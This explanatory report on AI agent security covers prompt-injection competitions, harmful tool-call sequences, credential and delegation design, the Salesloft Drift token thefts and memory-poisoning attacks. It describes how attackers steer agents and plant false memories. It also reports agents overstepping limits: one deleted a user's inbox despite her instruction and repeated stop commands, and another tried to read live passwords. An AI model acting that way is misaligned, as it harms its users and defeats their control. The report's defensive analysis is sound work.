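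The same trick would defeat the clerk's end-of-day list if the payments agent writes it. The company could avoid this by producing the list from the bank's records.

### How often injection succeeds

Researchers began by testing agents against fixed sets of attacks. AgentDojo, a test suite from 2024, gives an agent an ordinary task and hides, in the material the agent reads, an instruction to do something else. An automated attack succeeds if the agent carries out the hidden instruction. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a contest that used AgentDojo with human attackers. Their attacks succeeded only if the agent also finished the user's task, which makes an attack harder to notice.

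Fixed attacks go out of date quickly. Dziemian and colleagues point out that attackers who adapted their methods have beaten defences that had reported an attack success rate of zero. Public competitions deal with this by paying people to find new attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition on agents run by Gray Swan, an AI security company. In one example, a user persuaded an AI medical assistant to open another patient's records.

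Gray Swan's next competition, in late 2025, focused on instructions hidden in outside material. Dziemian and colleagues report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of them (about 3%) succeeded. In most scenarios, the attacker had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave it out of its reply to the user. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest success rate, 0.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, 8.5%. The researchers found no statistically significant link between a model's general ability and its resistance.

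Conditions favoured the attackers, who could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call the rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single message and don't claim to measure how often real attacks succeed.

The success rate per attempt also understates the danger from a persistent attacker. At least one attack worked against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would succeed at least once 39% of the time. The furniture company might notice 100 strange invoices, but an attacker could send one invoice to each of 100 companies that use the same model. Attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 also worked 44% to 81% of the time against the other models.

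Developers have since released newer models, and some resist attacks better. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks from the competition, 45% worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Gray Swan has kept repeating the contest, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Trajectory Labs' tests for Anthropic covered more recent models and also found that resistance varied widely between them. Each test used different attacks, so the results don't form a trend.

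### Safe tools in an unsafe order

A company might review each of the payments agent's tools, find every one acceptable and still have an unsafe agent. Suppose a thief breaks into a supplier's email account and writes that the supplier has changed banks. A week later the supplier sends a genuine invoice for $38,000.

| Step | What the agent does | What a check on this step alone would find |
|---|---|---|
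| 1 | Reads the email | The agent may read the accounts mailbox. |
| 2 | Changes the bank details | The request came from the supplier's usual address, and no money moves. |
| 3 | Matches the invoice to a purchase order | The goods and the price are correct. |
| 4 | Pays the invoice | The supplier is approved and the amount is right. |

Every step passes, and the thief gets $38,000. Many companies guard against this fraud by having one person edit supplier records and another release payments, but here the agent does both. To stop the fraud, the software has to take step 2 into account at step 4, for example by holding any payment to bank details that changed in the past 30 days until the clerk has phoned the supplier.

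In *STAC*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) built 483 harmful sequences of this kind and tested eight models. In one, the user asks the agent to compress an important document to save space, then to delete the original because the compressed copy has everything in it. Finally, the user asks it to delete all compressed files, which destroys the only copy. On average, the attacks succeeded 91.2% of the time within three tries at the last step.

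That figure overstates how much the sequence contributes. Li and colleagues wrote the early steps into the conversation as if they had already happened, so the agents under test didn't perform them. When the researchers requested only the final action, in 390 of the cases, it succeeded 72.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the full sequence. The sequence therefore added about 22 percentage points.

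The attackers also knew a lot about the systems. In a smaller test on real file and browser tools, where the attackers had to discover the contents, 35.5% of attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded. In all these tests the attacker was the agent's own user, so the results apply best to attacks by a dishonest employee or through a stolen account.

Defences that examined the whole conversation helped only briefly. Li and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 to weigh the harms and benefits of each tool call in light of everything the user had asked for. This cut the attack success rate on the first try from 87.4% to 58.6%, but by the third try the rate had returned to 86.7%.

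Sequences of tool calls can also do harm when nobody intends it and every tool is read-only. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an employee who asks an assistant to prepare an expense report. The assistant finds a restaurant charge on a bank statement, a lunch in the calendar, a contact card showing that the guest recruits for a competitor, and a web search about whether non-compete agreements are valid. It infers that the employee may be looking for another job and includes this in a report that goes to the manager.

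Qiao and colleagues wrote 1,000 cases like this and tested six models on them. The models completed 98.0% of the tasks and revealed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6% of cases. This suggests that agents seldom withhold such a conclusion once they have the clues. Every case contained the clues by design, so the rate doesn't measure how often ordinary office work would produce such a leak.

Rules for individual tools can't prevent either kind of harm. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) points out that separately authorized calls can add up to more access than any one policy was meant to give. A review of research on agents and privacy, *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), found that leaks from combined information were among the least covered risks. It recommends information-flow control, in which software tracks where data came from and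 restricts where it can go. In the expense example, this control could keep anything from the search history out of a report to the manager.

### Does the number of tools measure the risk?

Counting an agent's tools is easy and gives some indication of its risk. Every extra tool gives the model another chance to choose wrongly, and every tool from an outside developer is another thing an attacker could compromise. The number of possible sequences also grows much faster than the number of tools. Five tools allow 20 ordered pairs of different tools, and 20 tools allow 380.

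The number of tools an agent has is a poor measure of what it can do. An agent with 30 tools for reading public exchange rates can do less harm than one with a single tool that pays any amount to any account. A computer-use agent may have only one or two tools, but with them it can do anything a person could do at the same computer. A developer can also combine ten tools into one with a menu of ten functions, which reduces the count by nine without changing the actions available to the agent.

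The Gray Swan competition shows that an agent with greater reach is not always more vulnerable to injection. Attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time against agents with a set of specific tools and 3.1% of the time against computer-use agents, whose reach is usually greater. For Gemini 2.5 Pro the order was reversed, with 8.9% against specific tools and 16.2% against computer use. The scenarios differed between the two groups, so the type of tool may not explain the gap. These rates measure how likely an attack is to succeed, but a company also needs to know how much a successful attack could change.

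A better inventory would list what each tool can change, how much it can change at most in one call, and whether anyone can reverse the change. For the furniture company, it would show that most of the danger comes from two tools, the one that edits supplier records and the one that releases money.

### Least privilege and lost usefulness

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say organisations should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out the payments agent and much else that companies want agents for, so in practice companies have to decide which permissions are worth the risk.

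Removing some permissions from an agent creates much more work for staff than removing others. Suppose 12 suppliers change their bank details each month, and the clerk needs 15 minutes to phone each one and update the record. Taking away the agent's tool for changing bank details adds three hours to the clerk's work each month and prevents the $38,000 theft, as long as the clerk makes the calls. If the clerk also had to release all 1,000 payments at a minute each, that would add almost 17 more hours and defeat much of the purpose of having an agent.

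The company can also narrow a permission without removing it. Its invoices come to about $95,000 per working day, so a daily limit of $200,000 would rarely interfere with normal work, and it would reduce the most the agent could lose in a day from $5 million to $200,000. The same approach would help in an example from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners. An agent that installs security updates has write access to the entire file system, and an insider gets it to delete the firewall logs while it is installing a patch. The agent needed write access to the software folders, but not to the logs.

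Limits like these are more precise than trying to make the model itself more cautious. A payment limit in the bank's software, for example, blocks only payments above that limit. Gupta and colleagues tried to make models more cautious by strengthening the internal signal associated with refusal. In Mistral and Llama, the setting that removed nearly all unsafe tool calls also removed 87% to 90% of harmless ones.

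The model may also assume limits that don't exist. In one of Cartagena and Teixeira's runs, Claude recognised that a request was an attempt to manipulate it but still tried to read four sets of live passwords and keys, reasoning that the access controls would decide whether the user had permission. Software blocked the calls in that run, but they would have gone through in the runs without it.

Blocking an agent's forbidden tool calls can prevent harm, but it may not reduce how often the agent attempts them. Cartagena and Teixeira tested software that blocks forbidden calls and hides personal data. Under neutral instructions, it reduced leaks by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model, but they detected no fall in the number of forbidden calls the models attempted. A company that sees no harm for six months might conclude that its agent no longer needs the limit, even though the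 limit is what prevented the harm. The company could check the log of blocked calls to see whether the agent was still attempting them.

Tight permissions also need upkeep. Some payments will exceed the daily limit for good reasons, such as a large seasonal order, and will have to wait until the clerk returns. Each delay is a reason to raise the limit. In the agencies' procurement scenario, the organisation had given its agent broad access to reduce this kind of friction, and it never reviewed the permissions after the first day.

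## Identity: whose authority the agent uses

When the payments agent asks the bank to send $4,200 to a timber supplier, the bank's system receives the request and a credential, which is a password, key or token that the bank accepts as proof of who is asking. The system has no access to the model or its reasons for paying. If a thief copies the credential and sends a different request, the bank will probably pay that too.

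### Four questions about one payment

Authentication establishes who is acting, such as a company's payments agent. Authorisation determines what the agent may do, such as pay approved suppliers up to $10,000 each. Delegation links the agent to whoever it acts for, such as the clerk who started the day's payment run. Attribution identifies who is accountable for the result, perhaps the finance manager who put the agent into service.

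A system can get one of these right and another wrong. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of the research, Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out that permission to read a document need not include permission to send it to anyone. Likewise, a bank can know exactly which agent is requesting a payment without knowing whether anyone asked the agent to make it.

None of these questions arise for the model in the invoice reader, because the clerk makes the payments. The bank authenticates the clerk, applies the clerk's limits and records the clerk's name. The company still needs to control who uses the model, and its software may need a key to the model vendor's service. A thief with that key could run up a bill with the vendor, but couldn't pay anyone from the company's account.

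Companies have to answer for what a static deployment, such as a chatbot, tells people. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) discusses a case in which Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information its chatbot had given. The judge held the airline responsible because the chatbot was part of its own digital infrastructure. A company that blames its payments agent for a missing payment may also be held responsible.

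Agents make it harder to work out what happened inside the company that uses them. Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, explain that most online services trace actions through accounts. An agent may log in once and then carry out thousands of actions over a long period, sometimes for several people, so the account name alone won't show whose instruction led to which action. If something goes wrong, the blame could lie with the developer, the platform that hosts the agent, the company that deployed it, the person it was acting for, or an attacker who manipulated it.

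### Three ways to give the agent access

The furniture company could let the agent use the clerk's login or a service account (an account for software rather than a person) shared among several programs. Or it could give the agent its own identity and a new, short-lived permission for each payment run.

| Design | What a thief of the credential could do | What the log shows | How the company withdraws access |
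|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk's login | Anything the clerk can do, including reading email and paying from the $5 million account | The clerk's name, whoever acted | It changes the password, which also locks out the clerk for a while |
| A shared service account | Anything that any of the programs can do | The account's name, but not which program acted | It replaces the key in every program that uses the account |
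| The agent's own identity with a short-lived permission | Only what the permission allows, until it expires | The agent, the clerk who delegated the run, and the permission | It cancels the permission or disables the agent, and everything else keeps working |

Giving the agent the clerk's login is the quickest option to set up, but it makes mistakes hard to investigate. After a wrong payment, the clerk can blame the agent, and nobody can check which of them made it. A borrowed login can also cause harm even if nobody steals it. In a hypothetical example from South and colleagues, an agent logs in to a medical portal with credentials that don't describe its limits. The portal treats it as a doctor and gives it a patient's full records, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can only process text, so it makes a diagnosis without the video, and the physician overlooks its standard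 warning that it didn't use everything.

A service account shared by several programs has all the permissions that any of them needs. If the payments agent shares an account with a backup program that reads every file and a reporting program that reads the payroll, a thief who steals the agent's key can read both. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that attackers can steal keys that organisations share between agents, protect poorly or never change. Replacing a shared key interrupts every program that uses it, so staff have a reason to put it off. If the company replaces the key once a year, a thief who steals it at a random moment can use it for six months on average, unless someone notices.

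With the third design, the clerk might approve a day's run of about 48 invoices worth $95,000. Software would then issue a permission that lasts an hour and allows payment of only those invoices, at those amounts, to the bank accounts already on file. A thief who stole the permission at a random moment would have half an hour on average to use it, and could do little except pay the company's suppliers slightly early.

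In the third design, the agent must prove its identity each time it asks for a permission. If it does this with a long-lived key, anyone who stole the key could ask for permissions too. Zhou and Zhang describe designs that keep reusable credentials away from the agent. In one, a separate program holds the credentials, checks that the user approved the exact operation, and then carries it out.

The bank also has to be able to enforce the permission. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one particular summary to Alice, and the system turns this into a credential that permits sending mail. The mail service checks the credential correctly and would still let the agent send anything to anyone. In simplified form, their condition for avoiding this is

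$$E \subseteq P,$$

where *P* is the set of actions the user approved and *E* is the set the credentials and checks allow. In the furniture company's case, *P* contains 48 payments. If the bank's system recognises only a general permission to make payments, *E* contains every payment the account could fund, and the company has lost most of the benefit of the third design.

### The confused deputy

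An attacker can use a credential without stealing it by getting a program that already has it to act on the attacker's behalf. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, after a 1988 paper by Hardy. *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. A user could name a file for the compiler to write debugging information to. The compiler also kept statistics for Tymshare, so the operating system let it write to any file in its own directory, which held the company's billing records too.

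The procurement scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, described earlier, follows the same pattern.

| Step | Tymshare's compiler | The procurement agent |
|---|---|---|
| The program receives authority of its own | It may write to any file in its directory | It has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts |
| Someone with less authority makes a request | A user names the billing file as the place for debugging information | An attacker takes over a minor tool and sends carefully worded requests |
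| The program uses its own authority to comply | It asks to write to the billing file | It changes contracts and approves payments |
| The check passes | The operating system confirms that the compiler may write there | Other systems recognise a trusted agent |
| The harm follows | Tymshare loses its billing information | The payments go out, and the logs look legitimate |

Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler used the user's authority for the debugging file and its own for the statistics, but had no way to specify which one it was using. The code had been correct until Tymshare gave the compiler its extra permission. A list of forbidden file names wouldn't have solved the problem, because the directory held other sensitive files and some users had good reason to write there.

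Tymshare first let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities. A capability is a single object that both identifies a file and gives permission to use it. A user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A user without access to the billing file would have no such capability to pass.

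The same idea would help the payments agent. The company could give it a capability to pay the timber supplier's account on file. If an invoice gave a different account, the agent would have no capability to pay that one, however persuasive the invoice was. But an agent that also had a capability to edit supplier records could still be confused into using it. Capabilities stop a program from using the wrong authority by accident, but the program must still decide when to use an authority it legitimately has.

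Agents are also easier to confuse than the compiler was. The compiler's user could choose only the file, because the compiler's code fixed everything else. The sender of an invoice, even without an account with the company, may use prompt injection to influence which tool the agent uses and what details it enters.

### Old approvals and leftover credentials

The confused deputy misuses a valid permission. Other failures come from permissions that should have ended. Suppose that when the payments agent starts on Monday, software confirms that it may pay supplier 118. On Tuesday the company blocks that supplier because it suspects fraud. If the software doesn't check again until the agent restarts on Friday, the agent can keep paying the supplier for three more days.

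The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an attack on a customer-support agent. The organisation adds a scheduling component from an outside company and gives it broad access at start-up, without properly reviewing what it needs. An attacker takes over the component and, because the agent still relies on stored approvals, can use account-management functions that should require a check on every request. From there, the attacker reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds.

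Checking every request would close this gap. But as Zhou and Zhang explain, withdrawing an agent's credential doesn't cancel requests it has already submitted. If the company disables the agent at 2 p.m., a payment the agent requested a minute earlier can still go through unless the bank cancels it. Likewise, withdrawing access to data prevents further reading but doesn't recover anything the agent has already sent out.

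An agent can also pay twice without breaking any rule on individual payments. If the bank's confirmation of a $4,200 payment gets lost, the agent may try again. Services that check for duplicates can catch this when both attempts carry the same reference. But the agent may instead split the amount into, say, two payments of $2,100, which won't match the original request. To prevent this, the company's software has to record that $4,200 may already have gone out, and count it against the invoice until the bank confirms what happened.

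Credentials can keep working after the agent is retired. If the company gives up on the payments agent after a three-month trial and forgets to cancel its key, the key still works, and nobody is likely to be watching the account. Closing a departing employee's accounts is usually on someone's checklist, but an agent has no end date unless someone sets one. If the agent uses the clerk's login instead, closing the account when the clerk resigns stops the agent, so the company may be tempted to keep a former employee's login open.

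The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend credentials that expire when the job is done, so that none are left over. They also recommend that organisations keep a register of agents, compare it regularly with the agents that are running, and refuse any key that isn't on it. The comparison can reveal registered keys with no running agent, which are probably left over from old projects, and unregistered agents, which employees may have set up without telling anyone.

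### The Salesloft Drift thefts

In August 2025, attackers took data from many companies at once, using stolen credentials for connections to Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft. The companies had connected Drift to their Salesforce accounts, where they kept customer records.

The connections used OAuth, a standard that lets one service use an account at another without having the account's password. The account's owner approves the connection once, and the service receives a token to present with its requests. It may also receive a refresh token, which it can exchange for new tokens later. South and colleagues note that OAuth's designers wanted access to continue while the user was offline. An agent can therefore keep working overnight, but anyone who steals its tokens can also use the account while the owner is away.

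The Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that an attacker used stolen Drift tokens to export large volumes of data from companies' Salesforce accounts from 8 August until at least 18 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Decipher's *UNC6395 Expands Data Theft Campaign to Email OAuth Tokens* (2025) reports that the attacker also targeted tokens for Drift's other connections, including email. Google advised customers to treat all of those tokens as compromised.

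*Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, an alert from the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, reports that Salesloft confirmed intruders had been in its development platform between March and June and had stolen the tokens. If they took the tokens during those months, the tokens still worked more than five weeks later. Replacing the ordinary tokens frequently wouldn't have been enough, because the attackers also had refresh tokens.

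The headline of CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* accurately linked the thefts to a third-party AI agent, but the failure was in the credentials, not the model's judgement. The attackers presented the tokens to Salesforce themselves and didn't need to trick the chat agent, so even a model that never made a mistake would not have prevented the thefts.

The connection to Salesforce still meets the test for added exposure, because a chatbot that only answered questions would have had no Salesforce tokens to steal. But an ordinary program with the same access would have created the same exposure, so the case is weak evidence that AI agents are especially dangerous. It is much stronger evidence that it is dangerous to let one vendor hold long-lived tokens for hundreds of companies. Businesses that want agents to work across all their systems will probably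 create more arrangements like this.

### Proposed remedies

South and colleagues propose extending OAuth and a related login standard, OpenID Connect, to record delegation. The user and the agent would each have a token, and the user would sign a delegation token that refers to both. The delegation token would set out what the agent may do and when its permission expires, and could specify where other services can check whether the user has withdrawn that permission. A bank could confirm all this before accepting a payment.

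They recommend defining permissions mainly as precise rules about resources, such as which files or accounts an agent may use. A phrase like "sensitive data" is too vague for software to enforce reliably. A model could draft the rules from the clerk's plain-language description, and the clerk would check them. The drawbacks are that users may have to sign in separately for each service and that the company running the login system could track which services each agent uses.

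An agent's account may still identify it too broadly. If the furniture company runs three copies of its agent at once and one reads a malicious invoice, the shared account name doesn't show which one. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose an identifier for each instance, which is roughly a single session with one user. The identifier would come with information such as the system's safety tests, its past incidents and the company running it. They compare it to an aircraft's tail number, which leads to that plane's maintenance history.

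An attacker could alter such an ID on its way to the bank, invent one, or attach a genuine one to a different agent. Chan and colleagues think existing encryption, digital signatures and methods for tying an ID to a system's output could deal with these attacks. They recommend only limited experiments for now, and consider IDs most worthwhile where agents handle money or contact people. They would still let agents without IDs use services, perhaps with a limit on the number of requests. This keeps services open, but an attacker who can't forge an ID could still use them without one.

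Some newer schemes deal specifically with payments. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which ties a signed authorisation to the contents of a particular transaction. If someone changes the payee afterwards, the authorisation no longer matches. *Provable Authority* itself proposes checking agents against the same record of authority that an organisation keeps for its staff. Before each transaction, software would confirm that the authority is current, set the amount aside against the agent's limits, and only then issue a single-use credential. That would prevent many of the problems with old approvals, and a thief would gain little from a used credential.

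None of these proposals would reliably have stopped the $38,000 theft described earlier, in which a thief wrote from a supplier's hacked email account and the agent changed the bank details. The agent was genuine, the clerk had delegated the work, and the agent had permission to edit the record and to pay. A signed authorisation would have contained the thief's account number, because that was the number on file. Better records would have helped afterwards by showing which instance of the agent changed the details and which email it had read. The company could then have looked for other payments to the same account.

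Precise permissions would still limit the loss. But South and colleagues acknowledge that prompt injection could lead a model to draft or accept broader permissions than the user intended, so the clerk has to read the permissions before approving them.

As a further safeguard, Zhou and Zhang suggest specifying what each source of information may decide. If a user has allowed an agent to write to Alice, a trusted directory can supply her address. A document containing an instruction to copy in Bob can't make him a recipient, even if the rest of the document is useful. By the same rule, a supplier's email could alert the furniture company to new bank details but couldn't authorise the change.

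## Memory: how stored information changes later behaviour

If a payments agent saves part of an email, that email can affect a payment weeks later. The agent might note, for example, which suppliers send invoices without order numbers, so that it doesn't have to work this out every month. If a note is wrong, the agent may act on it in a later session, where nobody can see where the note came from.

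Ordinary databases can also hold wrong entries for years, but a supplier database usually has fixed fields and a log of who changed them. Agents often write their memory as free text. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that typically nothing checks an entry after the model decides to save it and before it is stored.

### Kinds of memory

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that hold its general knowledge and abilities. Running the agent doesn't change them, so anything the agent learns while working has to reach the model later as text.

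| Where the text is | Example in the payments agent | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Context window, the text the model can read at one time | The agent's instructions, the invoice it is checking and recent tool results | Until the session ends or the window fills up |
| Session notes | A list of which of today's 48 invoices it has paid | Usually until the job ends |
| Long-term store | A note that the timber supplier sends one invoice per delivery | Until someone or some program deletes it |
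| Retrieved documents | Purchase orders and contracts that other people wrote | As long as the company keeps them |

The model reads only the context window, so notes and documents affect it only when software copies them there. When the window fills, many agents use compaction, which replaces earlier text with a shorter summary.

Dash and colleagues describe four ways in which text gets into long-term memory. Someone can explicitly tell the agent to save it, or the agent can have standing instructions to save anything useful. Compaction can add a summary to the store. Some agents also turn a finished job into a procedure to reuse. In all but the first case, the model decides what to keep.

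### A bank account in the agent's notes

On 2 March, a thief uses the timber supplier's hacked email account to send the furniture company a new bank account number for all future invoices. No invoice is due, so the agent pays nothing that day, but it saves a note with the new number. On 27 March, a genuine invoice for $4,200 arrives. Software searches the memory for the supplier's name and puts the note in the context window beside the invoice. The agent then sends the money to the thief, and it may keep doing so every month until someone notices.

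Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe this cycle with two equations:

$$c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t).$$

Before session *t*, the retrieval rule *ρ* uses the new request *x* to select text *c* from memory *M*. After the session, the writing rule *U* updates *M* using the session record *τ*, which includes everything the agent read. The email is in *τ* on 2 March and the note is in *c* on 27 March, without the thief needing to do anything in between.

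The agent in the earlier $38,000 theft edited the supplier's record, so a 30-day hold on payments to changed bank details would have caught it. Here the record never changes, so the hold doesn't apply. The theft works only because the payment tool accepts an account number from the agent. A tool that could pay only the account on file would prevent it.

Anyone investigating the payment would find a genuine invoice and a note of unknown origin. Dash and colleagues found no robust way to trace memory entries to their sources in current systems. Searching the memory for the thief's exact words might also fail, because the software may have summarised or rewritten them (*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, 2026).

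### Early experiments on memory poisoning

Planting false information in an agent's memory is called memory poisoning. In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) tested it on a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a health-records agent. They put a few false examples directly into each agent's memory, making up less than 0.1% of its contents, and designed a trigger phrase that would make the agent retrieve them. When a request contained the trigger, the agent retrieved the false examples 82% of the time, and the attack succeeded from start to finish 63% of the time. Performance on other requests fell by less than 1%.

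The attacker in this experiment could write to the store and inspect the model that searched it. Write access is plausible if the store includes public pages that anyone can edit. Chen and colleagues showed that their triggers also worked on search models they hadn't inspected. The least realistic assumption is that the trigger appears in the user's request, because a thief who could change what the clerk asks the payments agent to do would have easier ways to steal.

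*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack, MINJA, that requires only an ordinary user's account, with no direct access to the agent's memory and no trigger. In the paper's medical example, the attacker asks about patient A and adds that A's data is now under patient B. The agent answers accordingly and stores the exchange as an example for later use. The attacker repeats this with shorter and shorter additions until the stored request looks normal. When someone else asks for A's prescription, the agent may retrieve these examples and look up B's instead.

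On average, MINJA got false records into memory 98.2% of the time, and the attack succeeded 76.8% of the time. But MINJA relies on all users sharing one memory. A company that gives each user a separate memory would block it, unless the attacker took over someone's account. The agents tested also stored whole exchanges, while many real systems keep only selected facts. *MemPoison* (2026) criticises earlier attacks for relying on simplifying assumptions and asks whether an attack can work despite this selection.

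### The 2026 attacks

More recent attacks need neither an account nor access to the memory store. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes earlier research in which malicious web pages got agents to store instructions that later changed their behaviour. In *Hidden in Memory*, by Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), the attacker controlled only a document that a user shows to an assistant. The document contained text designed to make the assistant save a false fact about the user, such as a preference for uploading files to a particular address.

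They tested each stage separately. To measure retrieval and use, they put false memories in a store with harmless ones and started a new session. These are their results for memories meant to change an agent's actions, when the later request was on a related topic.

| Model | Saved the false memory | Retrieved it later | Acted on it once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 98% | 83% |
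| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |

The models differed most in what they saved. Claude rarely saved a false memory, but more often than not acted on one that was already stored. When a separate program managed the memory, Pulipaka and colleagues found that the whole attack succeeded 3% to 66% of the time for related requests and at most 5% of the time for unrelated ones. The range for related requests is more relevant to the payments agent, because a false note about a supplier's bank account relates to every invoice from that supplier.

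They also tried 25 of their successful attacks on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude. Each assistant saved the false memory in 24 cases. This shows that the problem also occurs outside their test software, but it doesn't give a success rate for new attacks, because they chose attacks that had already worked.

The risk depends on the design of an agent's memory as well as on its model. Dash and colleagues ran two agent programs, OpenClaw and Hermes, on the same model and gave them 3,240 test cases. False information got into OpenClaw's memory 34% of the time and Hermes's 67% of the time. To succeed, an attack must get false information saved, and that information must later influence the agent. Multiplying the rates of these two steps for each type of attack gives an average success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. Hermes saves more freely and loads its memory at the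 start of every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model calls a search tool. The programs differ in other ways, and Dash and colleagues tested only one model, so memory design may not explain the whole gap.

Yang and colleagues tracked planted text for longer. They linked office, travel, banking and messaging tasks into 155 sequences of up to 60 sessions, added the attacker's text to a single tool result, and compared five memory systems. Using the model GPT-5.6 Luna, the agent did what the attacker wanted in at least one later session for 15% to 46% of the sequences drawn from a single field, depending on the memory system. This rose to 30% to 71% when the researchers tailored the text to each system.

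These experiments show that the attacks can work, but not how often anyone tries them. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario) lists memory poisoning among the main risks to agents and cites an attack on Gemini's memory. Pulipaka and colleagues cite industry reports that companies' recommendations and malicious web pages have corrupted assistants' memories. Neither source estimates how much damage such attacks have done.

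### Defences against poisoning

Companies can filter what the agent reads, but filters built for prompt injection mostly look for commands. The best filter Dash and colleagues tested caught 84% of attacks that contained obvious signals such as commands, but only 42.5% of those that resembled ordinary facts or past experience. The timber supplier's email could easily pass as an ordinary notice. Adapting the filter to memory poisoning didn't help.

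A company can also instruct the model not to save memories from outside documents. Pulipaka and colleagues found that a simple instruction lowered GPT-5.5's rate of saving false memories only from 91.5% to 82.5%. Wording refined through repeated tests lowered it to 2%, or 7% when the attacker adapted. With Kimi K2.6, the refined wording reduced the rate from 81% to 2.5%, but an adapted attack raised it to 37.5%. A company would therefore need to test the defence on its own model and against attackers who know about it.

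### The agent's own errors

An agent can also save a false note without any attacker. Suppose the payments agent misreads the timber supplier's contract and notes that the supplier may add 5% for delivery. Making this mistake once, on a $4,200 invoice, would cost the company $210. With the note, the agent can repeat the mistake every month, which would cost $2,520 a year, and each payment also looks like a precedent for the next.

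Agents that write their own procedures can reinforce errors like this. Dash and colleagues describe a program that treats every step as validated if it ran without an error message, and builds later versions of the procedure around that step. The bank accepts an overpayment without returning an error, so the agent receives no sign that the step was wrong.

Deleting the original note may not be enough to remove false information from an agent's memory, because the agent may have copied it. In one of the memory systems that Yang and colleagues tested, 63% of the sessions that retrieved tailored text planted by an attacker included copies the agent had made later. The experiment shows that false entries can spread through a memory, but it did not measure how often unintentional errors do.

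Memory can also change an agent's behaviour gradually, even when every note is true. In March the clerk approves an invoice with no order number because the buyer is on holiday. The same thing happens in April and May, each time for a good reason. The agent's notes record the three approvals but not the reasons, and by June it pays small invoices without order numbers, although the company never decided to drop the check.

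### An instruction lost through compaction

Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune on 23 February that an OpenClaw agent had deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta. The same setup had worked for weeks on a test inbox. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, she had told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete but do nothing until she approved. Her real inbox was so large that it filled the context window and triggered compaction, which replaces earlier context with a summary. Yue concluded that the summary had left out her instruction.

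The agent gave a different account. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* reports that when Yue asked whether it remembered the instruction, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This reply is weak evidence that the agent had the instruction while it was deleting emails. Yue had restated the instruction in her question, so the model could have given the same reply even if it hadn't had the instruction earlier.

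Compaction may not be the whole explanation. The programmer Simon Willison describes screenshots in which Yue told the agent several times to stop between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m., while it continued deleting. Losing her original instruction wouldn't explain why the agent ignored these new ones. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue had also tried to remove every instruction telling the agent to be proactive, and that she told another user she might have missed one.

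All these accounts rely on Yue's posts and screenshots. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that the agent "reportedly tried" to delete the emails, while the agent's own message said it had deleted or archived hundreds. The lost instruction is a plausible explanation, and it comes from the person best placed to give one, but nobody has published a log that confirms it.

Compaction can drop an instruction that the user gave once, and it can also keep a false claim that an attacker has repeated. Dash and colleagues repeated a false claim in the material an agent read, to make it seem important when the agent summarised its context. The claim got into OpenClaw's memory 45% of the time and Hermes's 85% of the time.

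### Harmless notes in the wrong place

The assistant in the earlier expense-report example combined several records in one session, but an agent with long-term memory can combine facts it learned months apart. Suppose the payments agent notes in February that the company paid a law firm for redundancy advice. In April it notes that the finance manager has cancelled a training course for the warehouse, and in May that a removal company has quoted for emptying that warehouse. Each note is useful for handling an invoice. In June a warehouse worker asks why the training company hasn't received its money, and the agent explains that the warehouse appears to be closing.

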